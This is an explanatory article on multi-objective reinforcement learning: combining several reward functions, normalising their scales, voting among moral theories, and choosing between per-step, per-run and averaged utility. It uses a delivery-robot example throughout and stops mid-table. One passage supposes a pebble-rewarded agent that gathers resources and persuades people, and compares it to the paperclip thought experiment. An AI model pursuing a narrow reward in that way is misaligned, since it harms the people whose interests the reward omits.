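# Combining several reward functions into one goal: choosing the utility function and learning a policy for it

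## What it means to train one agent on several rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures progress towards a goal. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Most research assumes a single reward, but real tasks usually involve several concerns, and designers often write a separate reward for each, such as one for finishing a job and one for avoiding damage. Someone then has to choose a function that combines the rewards into one goal, and a learning algorithm has to find behaviour that does well by that function. Multi-objective reinforcement learning covers both problems.

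### The standard model

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward for each such transition, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case, it gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

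The return is the sum of the rewards from one run. When a run has no fixed end, designers usually shrink later rewards by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so that the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 at the first step and about 3.9 at the tenth. Chance affects the environment and sometimes the agent's own choices, so one policy can produce different returns on different runs. The value of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the runs it might produce. With one reward function, the value is a single number, and the best policy has the highest value.

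A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) changes only the reward. At each step the agent now receives a vector reward, a list with one number per objective. Each number comes from its own reward specification, a rule that scores behaviour on that objective; an engineer may write the rule by hand, or a program may learn it from examples. Rewards add up separately for each objective, so the return is a vector as well. The expected return of a policy π is its value vector:

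**V**(π) = E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …]

### Why designers write rewards separately

One reason to use several rewards is that a task can go wrong in several unrelated ways. For a self-driving car, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) lists travel time, energy use and the expected harm to passengers, other people, animals and property. An engineer may be able to define wasted energy but not know how much extra energy the car should use to reduce a given risk to a pedestrian. With separate rewards, the engineer can postpone that decision.

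Objectives can also belong to different people. In *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe a lake with a dam. Farmers downstream need the operator to store water through winter and spring and release it in the irrigation season. People on the shore want the lake's level to stay within a range that avoids floods. Storing more water helps the farmers but raises the risk of flooding. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) consider giving every stakeholder a separate objective. They warn that most existing algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and that most research considers two to four.

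Rewards also differ in who or what checks them. A timestamp can confirm that a parcel arrived, but judging rudeness takes a person or a trained model. The same is true in language-model training, where the method in *EvoIdeator* (2026) scores each research idea on nine checklist items before merging the scores.

The common alternative is to combine the rewards by hand before training. In the reservoir case, an engineer might assign a large penalty to a flood, a positive reward to power output and a small penalty to each step of unmet irrigation demand, then train the agent and adjust the numbers until its behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineer sees only the policies produced by the numbers tried, and that doubling the reward for power does not simply double the power. They point to two studies of a wet clutch, where the controller has to engage the clutch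 quickly without losing much torque. The original study used one scalar reward and got acceptable results. A follow-up compared policies from several ways of combining the two objectives, and some were better than the original ones.

Merging rewards by hand also hides the reasons for a decision. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase, and its owner wants to know why it did not swerve. If the robot has one merged score, the owner can learn only that swerving would have lowered the score by some amount. If the scores are separate, the owner can learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. The owner may then think that the estimate is wrong, or that it is right but the risk was worth taking, and these two faults need different fixes.

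### Three policies and no winner

Keeping the scores apart does not settle what the agent should do when they conflict. Consider a robot that delivers parcels in an office building. Its task reward rises with deliveries, and its care reward rises when it avoids bumping into people and furniture. Only three policies are available, with these expected returns:

| Policy | Task | Care |
|---|---|---|
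| Fast | 10 | 1 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 |
| Careful | 1 | 10 |

Fast scores five points higher than Middle on task and four points lower on care. Careful scores five points higher than Middle on care and four points lower on task. Fast therefore leads Careful by nine points on task and trails it by nine on care.

One policy Pareto-dominates another if its value is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. None of the robot's three policies dominates another. Choosing a fourth policy worth (4, 5) would be a mistake, since Middle matches it on care and delivers more. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other available policy dominates, and here it contains all three.

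The front lets a designer discard bad options without knowing anyone's priorities, provided that a higher value of each score is always better. It gives only a partial ordering of the policies, meaning that some pairs have no clear winner.

A utility function, which much of the literature calls a scalarisation function, turns a vector of rewards, returns or values into one number, so that every pair of policies has an order or a tie. The choice of function can change which policy ranks highest, even when the robot and the building stay the same. If the owner adds the two scores, Fast and Careful tie at 11 and Middle comes last with 10. If the owner counts deliveries double, Fast wins with 21. If the owner judges each policy by its lower score, Middle wins with 5, while Fast and Careful each get 1.

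### The dispute over a single reward

Some researchers doubt that a vector of rewards is needed. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of one scalar (single-number) reward. If the hypothesis is right, a competent designer could in principle write the merged reward directly.

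*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, 2021) makes the separate and bolder conjecture that intelligence can arise from maximising a reward in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that only minimises hunger must still recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the spot. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every earlier step, yet it learned to balance influence against territory without being scored on that trade-off. The delivery robot might work the same way. If its owner cares only about long-run profit, that profit already reflects broken furniture and lost customers, so an agent that maximises it will learn how careful to be.

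Silver and colleagues also note that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and various attitudes to risk. They argue that a method for the general problem also covers special cases such as multi-objective learning, but that a method for a special case does not usually generalise.

In reply, Vamplew and colleagues argue that vector rewards are the more general case. A scalar is a vector of length one, so a method for vectors also covers scalars, but not the reverse. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) later formalized this by treating ordinary reinforcement learning as the case with one objective and a utility function that returns its input unchanged. The argument is mathematically correct, but it does not show that anyone needs a vector with more than one component. The reply gives other arguments for that.

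No choice of weights makes Middle the robot's best policy, so it lies outside what this literature calls the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one weighted sum. Yet an owner could sensibly prefer it. Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company that similarly prefers a site with two minerals to richer sites with one, because the mixed site gives something to clients with different interests. Some preferences can't be represented by any scalar utility function, such as those of an owner who compares policies on care first and looks at deliveries only to break exact ties, when the scores vary continuously.

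Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that learns about each objective separately can keep several policies ready and switch between them when priorities change, while an agent trained only on the merged score has no basis for adapting.

The reply's safety argument is more mixed. *Reward is enough* describes an agent that gets a reward of +1 for each round pebble it collects and might learn to use tools, quarry new pebbles, persuade people to help and found a corporation. The reply compares this to the thought experiment of a superintelligent agent that uses all available resources to make paperclips. The comparison is fair, but the problem is largely what the pebble reward leaves out, and a vector reward that left out the same things would fail in the same way. Separate rewards do help people notice a missing objective and see which trade-off produced a bad result.

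Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but it produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that an artificial agent with one external reward might likewise build its own internal objectives. But they argue that the agent would have to modify its own internal structure to do this, and that designers who already know the objectives would do better to specify them directly.

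### What the mathematics settles

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over what might happen, including gambles between outcomes. A scalar reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
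- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when the same chance of some third outcome is mixed into both.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two alternatives multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount that depends only on that step.

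Goals with several objectives violate independence more often than the other axioms. Suppose the robot's owner wants as many deliveries as possible, subject to an average care return of at least 5. Fast breaks this rule, so the owner prefers Careful to Fast. Suppose each option is then replaced by an even chance of that option or Careful. Careful mixed with itself is still worth (1, 10). Fast mixed with Careful averages (5.5, 5.5), which satisfies the rule and brings in far more deliveries, so the owner's preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues show the same reversal in another small problem. No scalar reward can express such a goal through its expected sum.

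The problem is easier to repair if only the fifth axiom fails. The other four still guarantee a utility for each complete history, so the designer can set the reward for each step to the change in utility it causes. That reward may depend on everything so far in the run, in which case the agent's state must include a record of the past. Roijers and colleagues warn that this larger problem can become intractable.

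Completeness raises a more philosophical difficulty. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that a person may have no common measure for happiness and justice, or even for a walk on the beach and breakfast. Writing a scalar reward forces the designer to compare them anyway. But having many objectives does not by itself rule out a scalar reward; the form of the goal matters more. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that a fixed function can combine several drives into one number, and if the weights depend on context, the designer can add the context to the state.

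Silver and Sutton, who wrote *Reward is enough* with two others, have since moved closer to its critics. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that pursuing a single reward signal does not, on the surface, seem to give a general-purpose AI that users can steer reliably. They sketch a neural network that selects and combines many measured signals into one scalar according to the user's goal. If a user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken, and the user's reported satisfaction would then correct it. The agent still maximises one number, but that number now comes from a learned merging function, which needs the same scrutiny as one written by hand.

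### The order of decisions

Hayes and colleagues recommend starting with what is known about the user's utility and which kinds of policy the user will allow. These determine what counts as a solution, which a designer needs to know before choosing an algorithm. If the algorithm produces several policies, the user also needs a way to choose among them.

It is easy to overlook the choice of which policies to allow. If the robot may toss a coin each morning to choose between Fast and Careful, its average return is (5.5, 5.5), which dominates Middle. An office manager might accept this, but Hayes and colleagues remark that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine.

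When the rewards are written separately, the designer first has to set their units. If the care specification had used points a tenth the size, the three policies would score (10, 10), (5, 50) and (1, 100), and an owner who judges by the lower score would switch from Middle to Fast even though their preferences hadn't changed. The designer then decides whether the utility function applies to the rewards at each step, to the return of each run (expected scalarised returns, or ESR) or to the average over many runs (scalarised expected returns, or SER), and chooses its form. Next, the designer compares the function's rankings with what the people concerned prefer, since a formula can look reasonable and still rank the robot's policies in an order that its owner rejects. Some combinations of function and environment have no best policy, so the designer also checks that one exists before training.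 The designer chooses the learning algorithm last, because many standard algorithms rely on scores that add up from one step to the next, and a non-linear utility function can break that property.

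## Putting separately written rewards on a common scale

Before setting units, a designer needs to know whether the rewards measure different things. The delivery robot's task and care scores do, so its owner has to trade one against the other. But suppose two engineers each write a rule for careful driving, one after watching the robot in a hospital and the other in a warehouse. Both rules are meant to describe the same goal, so if they conflict, at least one is wrong. The designer then needs to estimate the goal, because a compromise between the rules may preserve the error.

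### Several reports of one goal

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that the designer had a training environment in mind and chose a reward that leads to good behaviour there. In their model a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the time spent on grass. If the true weights are w, the probability that the designer writes the weights w̃ is

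P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × R(w̃, w))

where R(w̃, w) is the expected true reward of an agent that follows w̃ in the training environment, and β measures how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w. Weights that would have produced the same behaviour in training fit the evidence about equally well, so the agent stays uncertain about anything the training environment did not contain.

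The test used a simulated world of dirt, grass and targets. The designer's reward left out lava, which covered 5% of the test map, so an agent that optimized this reward as written could drive straight through it. Inverse reward design left the weight on lava uncertain, and the agent mostly went around it by planning for the worst plausible weights. Such an agent also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, like a pot of gold. The method is also slow, because the inference requires solving planning problems.

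Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, applied the idea to rewards written separately for each environment. Designers usually tune one reward until it works everywhere, and a change that fixes one room often breaks another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a new reward for each room. They assume that each written reward depends only on the true reward and its own environment, so the probabilities multiply:

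P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w)

The robot then plans with the average of this distribution.

The researchers compared writing rewards separately with writing a single joint reward. They tested 30 people in a grid world and 60 people who tuned a simulated robot arm near a person, a vase and a table, and every participant tried both methods. Participants saw the path that a hidden reward produced and moved sliders until the robot copied it. Writing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret, meaning lost true reward, in new environments. Separate rewards still had lower regret when the researchers applied inverse reward design to the joint reward, so the inference step alone does not explain the gain.

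In follow-up experiments, the method did best when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types, and about as well as joint design when each contained two or all five. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the time saved was no longer statistically significant. Unlike real designers, participants saw the desired path in advance, so the study measures how well people tune a reward once they know what the robot should do.

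Multiplying probabilities works badly when the reports contradict each other. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. One learning method infers from her words that she prefers toast, and another infers from her actions that she prefers cake. If both are confident, every candidate reward looks very unlikely to at least one of them, and the product can be meaningless. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather have the agent become less certain. They want a distribution over rewards with four properties:

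- It includes every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, in case errors affected the features independently.
- It includes trade-offs that lie between those of the two sources.
- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, it keeps that behaviour.
- It gives the two sources' behaviours roughly equal probability.

The Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) algorithm first draws a random fraction between 0 and 1. It simulates a set of runs in which that fraction comes from an agent following the first reward and the rest from an agent following the second. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to find one reward that explains the whole set. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of rewards. Each one leads to a blend of the two original behaviours, so the agent gets at least as much true reward as it would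 by following the worse of the two rewards.

MIRD has the last two properties but lacks the first two. A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates runs from all the mix-and-match rewards, which gives it the first two properties but weakens the third. Krasheninnikov and colleagues combined each method with a planner that avoids closing off plausible goals, and tested them in a toy kitchen where an agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast. One reward gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. The agent made dough with MIRD, since neither reward alone would lead it to make pasta, but left the flour alone with MIRD-IF, in case pasta was the real goal. The better choice depends on how much the designer trusts the two rewards.

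Adding the rewards did worse in this setting. When toast was worth 1 point and cake between 0.01 and 0.7, the agent with the summed reward always made toast. With MIRD it more often stopped at dough, though it sometimes did nothing. A sum can even discard something both sources agree on. In a four-state example, either reward alone takes the agent to a state with a certain feature, but their sum takes it to a state without that feature.

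### Why the scale is arbitrary

If the rewards describe different objectives, there is no single hidden reward to recover, and the designer has to decide how to compare them. The scores alone don't determine this. If every care score is doubled, an agent trained only on care still ranks Careful first, Middle second and Fast last. But doubling changes the merged choice, because Fast and Careful used to tie at 11 and Careful now beats Fast by 21 to 12.

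Economists face this problem when they compare different people's preferences. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* points out that one person's utility function has no natural unit. Alice's utility function can show that she cares more about one choice than another, but not that she prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as Bob prefers beer to vodka.

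Leaving the weights out does not make a sum neutral. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, show this by writing each reward as

rₖ = μₖ + σₖzₖ

where μₖ is its average, σₖ its standard deviation (a measure of spread) and zₖ the same reward rescaled to have average 0 and spread 1. Their training method compares each answer with others to the same prompt, so the averages cancel and the sum weights every zₖ by σₖ. The reward that varies most gets the most influence, whether or not anyone meant it to.

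When two rewards are on different scales, the agent improves on the one with the larger numbers and neglects the other. *Two is better than one* (2026) measured this in a language model trained on two rewards. When the method added them before rescaling, one contributed roughly ten times as much as the other to the signal that updates the model, and accuracy fell. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls it misweighting when rewards cover the right concerns but give them the wrong relative importance. Misweighting can be hard to spot because each reward looks correct on its own.

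### Fixed units, ranges and spreads

The most direct remedy is to fix an exchange rate between the rewards. The robot's owner might decide that avoiding one collision is worth four deliveries, or convert both scores into money. The rate doesn't depend on which policies are available. But the owner now has to make the comparison they had put off by writing separate rewards.

An option that takes less work is to divide each reward by a reference value. *MORAL* (2022) divides each one by the return of a policy learned for that reward alone. For the delivery robot, both references are 10. If someone doubles the care scores, the care reference doubles too and the change cancels out.

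Range normalisation instead maps the worst available score on each objective to 0 and the best to 1:

(score − worst) / (best − worst)

Variance normalisation subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. Both remove the effect of doubling a reward, but both depend on which policies are on the menu. Suppose an engineer adds a policy called Reckless, worth (10, −8), which Fast dominates. Adding the two scores with equal weights gives these totals:

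| Scaling | Fast | Middle | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Care doubled | 12 | 15 | 21 |
| Range, three policies | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Range, with Reckless added | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Variance, three policies | 0.09 | −0.18 | 0.09 |
| Variance, with Reckless added | 0.78 | 0.06 | −0.24 |

Adding Reckless widens the range of care scores from 9 points to 18, so each point of care counts half as much. Fast now wins, and Careful falls behind Middle. An owner would see the robot become less careful after an update that only added an option it never uses.

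The same thing can happen during training, when the agent discovers new extremes. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) uses the best value found so far as the top of the range, and warns that finding a better one can make training unstable. Designers can avoid this by fixing the scale early. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), for example, describes a method that estimates each reward's average and spread before training and then freezes them. A rare, huge penalty, such as one for a robot's fall, can also inflate the spread and shrink the differences between ordinary scores. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore recommends using the median and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores), which outliers barely affect.

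*Statistical normalization methods* argues for normalising by variance rather than range, using the example of Sophie, who is unsure which moral theory is right. She gives 99% credence to a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones, and 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and almost everything else is fine. Range normalisation makes one lie as bad as condemning ten billion people to agony, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. Variance normalisation gives such a two-level theory less power because it takes all the options into account, not just the extremes. Under range normalisation, a care reward that is either 0 or 1 would have a similar advantage over a delivery reward with a few extreme values.

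Variance normalisation has a weakness too, because duplicating an option can change its result. The Alignment Forum post *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* compares five normalisation methods and finds that only range normalisation is unaffected by duplicates. If the engineer adds an exact copy of Careful to the original three policies, variance normalisation breaks the tie slightly in favour of Fast.

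The result also depends on whether the designer normalises within each decision or once across all of them. Suppose every policy in one building scores between 9.9 and 10 on care. Normalising within that building stretches a difference of 0.1 to the full scale, and the robot may give up nine deliveries for a tiny gain in care. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends a scale that covers all the situations the decision-maker might face. Such a scale allows some decisions to matter more than others and avoids cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. However, the designer must estimate how scores are distributed across situations that haven't come up yet.

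None of these methods determines how much each objective should matter. Variance normalisation aims to give every reward equal influence, but an owner may want care to count for far more than deliveries. Equal variance also does not guarantee equal influence. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) finds that a reward that is active for only a few prompts contributes less to training overall, even after separate normalisation.

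### Voting instead of adding

Some rewards may have no common scale. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) consider an agent that is unsure which ethical theory is right. A utilitarian reward counts everyone harmed, while a deontological (rule-based) reward counts only the harm that the agent causes. The choice between −1 and −10 as the rule-based reward for causing harm is arbitrary, but it changes what an agent does if the agent adds the two rewards. Ecoffet and Lehman want each theory's influence to depend only on its credence, the probability the agent's designer assigns to that theory being right.

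The simplest voting methods use only rankings. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) describes majority voting, which gives one vote to the best action on each objective, and rank voting, which gives more points to higher-ranked actions. If we applied these methods to the delivery robot's policies, using its two rewards to rank them, majority voting would tie Fast and Careful, and rank voting would tie all three policies at two points each. Rankings omit the size of the differences, so both methods treat small and large sacrifices alike.

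In Ecoffet and Lehman's Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory. Every program has the same budget of votes for a run and can cast them for or against any action. The agent weights each program's votes by its credence in that program's theory and takes the action with the highest total. Ecoffet and Lehman tested this in small grid worlds built on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people and the agent can divert it towards one bystander.

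The programs learned to cast all their votes for their preferred action, however little was at stake. The theory with the higher credence therefore won whether the trolley threatened one person or ten. When each run contained two dilemmas, the programs learned to save some votes for the second, and the number of people began to affect the result. Nash voting also failed to compromise in a version where the agent could do nothing, divert the trolley towards two people or push one man in front of it. Diverting was a reasonable middle course, but apart from minor artefacts the agent never chose it. Training was also often unstable.

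Their alternative, variance voting, makes the votes reflect the actual strength of each preference. In state s, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the future reward that theory i expects after the action, μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions, and σᵢ is the typical spread of those values over the states the agent meets. Because σᵢ is calculated over many states, the theories' votes are stronger when more is at stake, and the agent chose the compromise when the credences were similar. It would still never choose the delivery robot's Middle policy, because the formula is a weighted sum once the σᵢ values stop changing, and no weighted sum makes Middle best.

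Variance voting also depends on which actions are available. Ecoffet and Lehman added a doomsday action worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the rule-based one. Neither theory favoured it and the agent never took it, but it increased the spread of the utilitarian values more than that of the rule-based values, which weakened the utilitarian votes on every other action. In many cases the agent stopped diverting the trolley and did nothing. Removing actions that every theory rejects would fix this example, but not one in which a third theory with a tiny credence favours doomsday.

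Arrow's theorem limits what any such method can do. If a deterministic voting rule never picks an action when every voter prefers another, and its choice between two actions never depends on a third, then the rule must always follow the same voter. Choosing a voter at random avoids the theorem, but if the agent draws again at every step, it will eventually act on a theory that favours a disastrous action, even if that theory has only 0.1% credence.

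### Zero points and double counting

The zero point of a reward is as arbitrary as its unit. Adding 10 to every policy's care return raises every sum equally, so the ranking by sum stays the same. But it changes the result for an owner who judges each policy by its lower score. The policies are now worth (10, 11), (5, 15) and (1, 20). Task is always the lower score, so the owner judges by task alone and chooses Fast instead of Middle. *MPO* (2025) warns that when a language model is trained to maximise its lowest reward, and one reward is always below the others, the result depends largely on that reward.

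Adding a constant to the reward at each step is safe only if the total added is the same for every run. If the designer adds a point at each step and runs differ in length, the robot can earn more by taking longer. Subtracting a point at each step rewards it for finishing early, even if it leaves parcels undelivered.

The cautious planner in inverse reward design has a similar problem. If the feature encoding happens to give one action a score of 0 under all possible weights, the planner picks that action unless another is better under every plausible set of weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards relative to a reference point. In their tests, the average features of behaviour in the training environment worked best as the reference point.

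Double counting happens when two specifications reward the same behaviour. Suppose the building manager adds a third reward for avoiding complaints, and its scores match the care scores exactly. The totals become 12 for Fast and 21 for Careful, the same as if the care reward had been doubled. Normalising each reward separately doesn't help, because each is already on a reasonable scale. The robot gives up too many deliveries for a little more care. In the training records, the two overlapping scores rise and fall together.

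Some voting rules have this problem too. Ecoffet and Lehman describe a vote with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rule-based theory. Each theory's budget equals its credence, and the strength of its vote is the square root of the budget it spends. Utilitarianism wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the designer then splits the rule-based theory into two versions with 20% each, their combined vote rises to 0.89 and they win, although they recommend the same action as before. Giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence avoids this.

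Bai and colleagues try to correct for overlap between rewards automatically. Their method estimates how strongly the rewards correlate and applies whitening, a transformation that makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal spread. In a test on a small language model, using whitening as well as normalising each reward separately raised the score on an instruction-following benchmark from 78.6 to 81.3 and changed the six other scores by less than two points.

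Whitening removes only part of the double counting, however. With two rewards of equal spread, it just divides their sum by a constant, so the ranking of the answers stays the same. With three rewards, two of them nearly identical, it reduces the pair's combined weight from 2 to about 1.4, compared with 1 for the third. Dropping one of the pair would remove the double counting completely, but the designer first has to establish that the two rewards measure the same objective, rather than separate objectives that happened to move together in training.

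## Choosing whether utility applies to steps, runs or averages

Once the rewards are on a suitable scale, the designer has to decide whether to apply the utility function to the reward at each step, the outcome of each run or the average of many runs. Unless the function is a weighted sum, this choice alone can change which policy is best.

### One function, three results

Let **G** be the return of one run and u the utility function. There are three criteria:

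- Scalarised expected returns (SER): average the returns over many runs, then apply the function. The score is u(E[**G**]).
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR): apply the function to each run's return, then average. The score is E[u(**G**)].
- Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR): apply the function at every step, then add up the results and average over runs. The score is E[u(**r**₁) + γu(**r**₂) + γ²u(**r**₃) + …].

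When Roijers and colleagues distinguished SER from ESR in 2013, they knew of no work on multi-objective Markov decision processes that used ESR. In 2021, Hayes and colleagues found that SER was still the most common choice. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes RSR as the default in reinforcement learning with a single reward.

If the utility function is linear, meaning a weighted sum with weights **w**, all three criteria give the same score, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages:

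**w** · E[**G**] = E[**w** · **G**] = E[**w** · **r**₁ + γ**w** · **r**₂ + …]

Other functions can break this equality. Suppose the delivery robot's owner judges by the lower of the two scores, and that the returns of Fast, Middle and Careful don't vary from run to run. Middle has a utility of 5 under both SER and ESR. The daily coin toss between Fast and Careful averages (5.5, 5.5), so it beats Middle under SER with a utility of 5.5. But each run returns either (10, 1) or (1, 10), and the lower score is 1 in both cases, so the coin toss has a utility of only 1 under ESR, which is worse than Middle.

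Under RSR, the result also depends on how the rewards are spread over the run. Suppose a run of Middle lasts ten steps, without discounting, and its return is (5, 5). If every step earns (0.5, 0.5), Middle scores 5. If the robot alternates between steps that earn (1, 0) and (0, 1), the lower reward is 0 at every step, so Middle scores 0.

The randomness can also come from the environment. Roijers and colleagues describe a choice between two actions, with a utility function that multiplies the objectives. One action leads with equal probability to a state with reward (3, 0) or a state with reward (0, 3), and the other always leads to a state with reward (1, 1). If the agent receives the reward only once, the risky action scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 under SER, but 0 under ESR because one objective is 0 in every run. The safe action scores 1 under both.

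In these examples SER favours the gamble, but a different function can reverse this. Hayes (2022) compares two lotteries using the function x₁² + x₂² in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*. The first pays (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second pays (1, 3) with 90% probability and (10, 2) with 10%. Under SER the first lottery scores higher, by 18 to 12.02. Under ESR the second scores higher, by 19.4 to 19, because ESR squares the rare 10 before averaging, which gives it a lot of weight.

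In *AETDICE*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) observed a similar difference in trained agents. They used recorded data to train a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers, with utility functions that favour balance between the groups. The taxi trained for ESR consistently served both groups within a run, while the one trained for SER served only one group in each run and achieved balance only across runs. The ESR taxi also based its choices partly on past trips. After serving one group three times, it switched to the other, whereas the SER taxi continued with the first.

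### Who bears the result

To choose between SER and ESR, a designer can ask whether good and bad runs average out for the person they affect. Roijers and colleagues recommend SER when the same user runs the policy many times and the returns accumulate. They recommend ESR when the policy runs only a few times, or when each run serves a different user.

Whether SER or ESR fits a commuter can depend on how their employer treats lateness. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a taxi costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, while a train costs 5 and takes 30 minutes. Someone who takes each on half the days pays 12.5 and travels for 20 minutes on average. Suppose they have 25 minutes to get to work, so they are late whenever they take the train. Hayes and colleagues point out that a flexible employer may accept some late days because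 early days compensate, in which case SER fits. If the employer fines the commuter for every late day, arriving early on other days doesn't cancel the fine, so ESR fits.

The designer also has to average the right quantity. Rădulescu and colleagues mention a commuter who must arrive on time on at least 75% of days. Average travel time can't show whether the commuter meets this target, since always taking 20 minutes gives the same average as alternating between 10 and 30. If the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for each punctual day and 0 for each late day, the average reward is the share of punctual days, so SER can express the target.

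The case for ESR is stronger in medical treatment, because a patient who goes through one course of treatment doesn't benefit from someone else's better outcome. Roijers and colleagues imagine a drug treatment policy that gives one patient strong symptom relief but severe side effects, and the next patient few side effects but little relief. The average across patients may look excellent even though each patient has a poor result.

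For the delivery robot, the choice depends on what the care score measures. A gentle day can make up for a rough one if the score measures wear on the owner's furniture, but if it measures injuries to visitors, the Careful days don't help a person hurt on a Fast day.

Regulations can also determine the choice. Hayes gives the example of a power plant that runs its policy once a day. An annual limit on carbon dioxide suits SER because clean days can offset dirty ones, while a daily limit calls for ESR.

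Even when results do average out, they may do so slowly. SER uses the expected return, which a limited number of runs only approximates. If the owner judges the coin-tossing robot by its average return over a fixed number of days, its expected score is:

| Days averaged | Expected score of the coin toss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 4.39 |
| 50 | 4.99 |
| 52 | 5.00 |
| No limit | 5.50 |

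Over short periods, the coin toss often picks one policy too many times, so it overtakes Middle only at 52 days, when its score is just above 5. An owner who reviews the robot every month should prefer Middle to the coin toss, even though SER ranks them the other way round. Alternating between Fast and Careful would avoid the problem, because it gives an average of exactly (5.5, 5.5) every two days.

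### When each step matters on its own

RSR suits effects that happen immediately and do not build up in the same way as the rewards. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, but many light bumps do not add up to one severe crash. Suppose harm is the square of the force. Ten bumps of force 1 cause 10 units of harm, and one crash of force 10 causes 100. If the designer adds up the forces before squaring, both runs get a harm of 100, so the agent has no reason to prefer the light bumps.

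Mertens and colleagues show that successor features are a form of RSR. The designer describes each step by a list of features **φ** and defines the reward as a weighted sum, **w** · **φ**. For each policy, the agent learns the expected discounted sum of every feature. If the task changes, the designer can change the weights and re-score the known policies without relearning those sums. This is mathematically the same as learning a value vector and applying a linear utility function to it.

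A designer can still include a non-linear effect that happens within one step. In the car example, the designer adds the square of the force as another feature, and the agent adds it up like the rest. With enough features, a weighted sum can represent any reward that depends only on the current state. To do this, the designer gives each state a feature that equals 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and uses the state's reward as the weight. But the method can only combine the summed features linearly, so in general it cannot express SER or ESR with a non-linear utility function.

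### Three workers and three toxic tasks

Mertens and colleagues compared the criteria in a simulated company where three workers share three toxic tasks. Every day the agent assigns one worker to each task, and a run lasts 30 days. More skilled workers absorb less of the toxin. Leaving out the random noise that the simulation adds, the daily doses are:

| Worker | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
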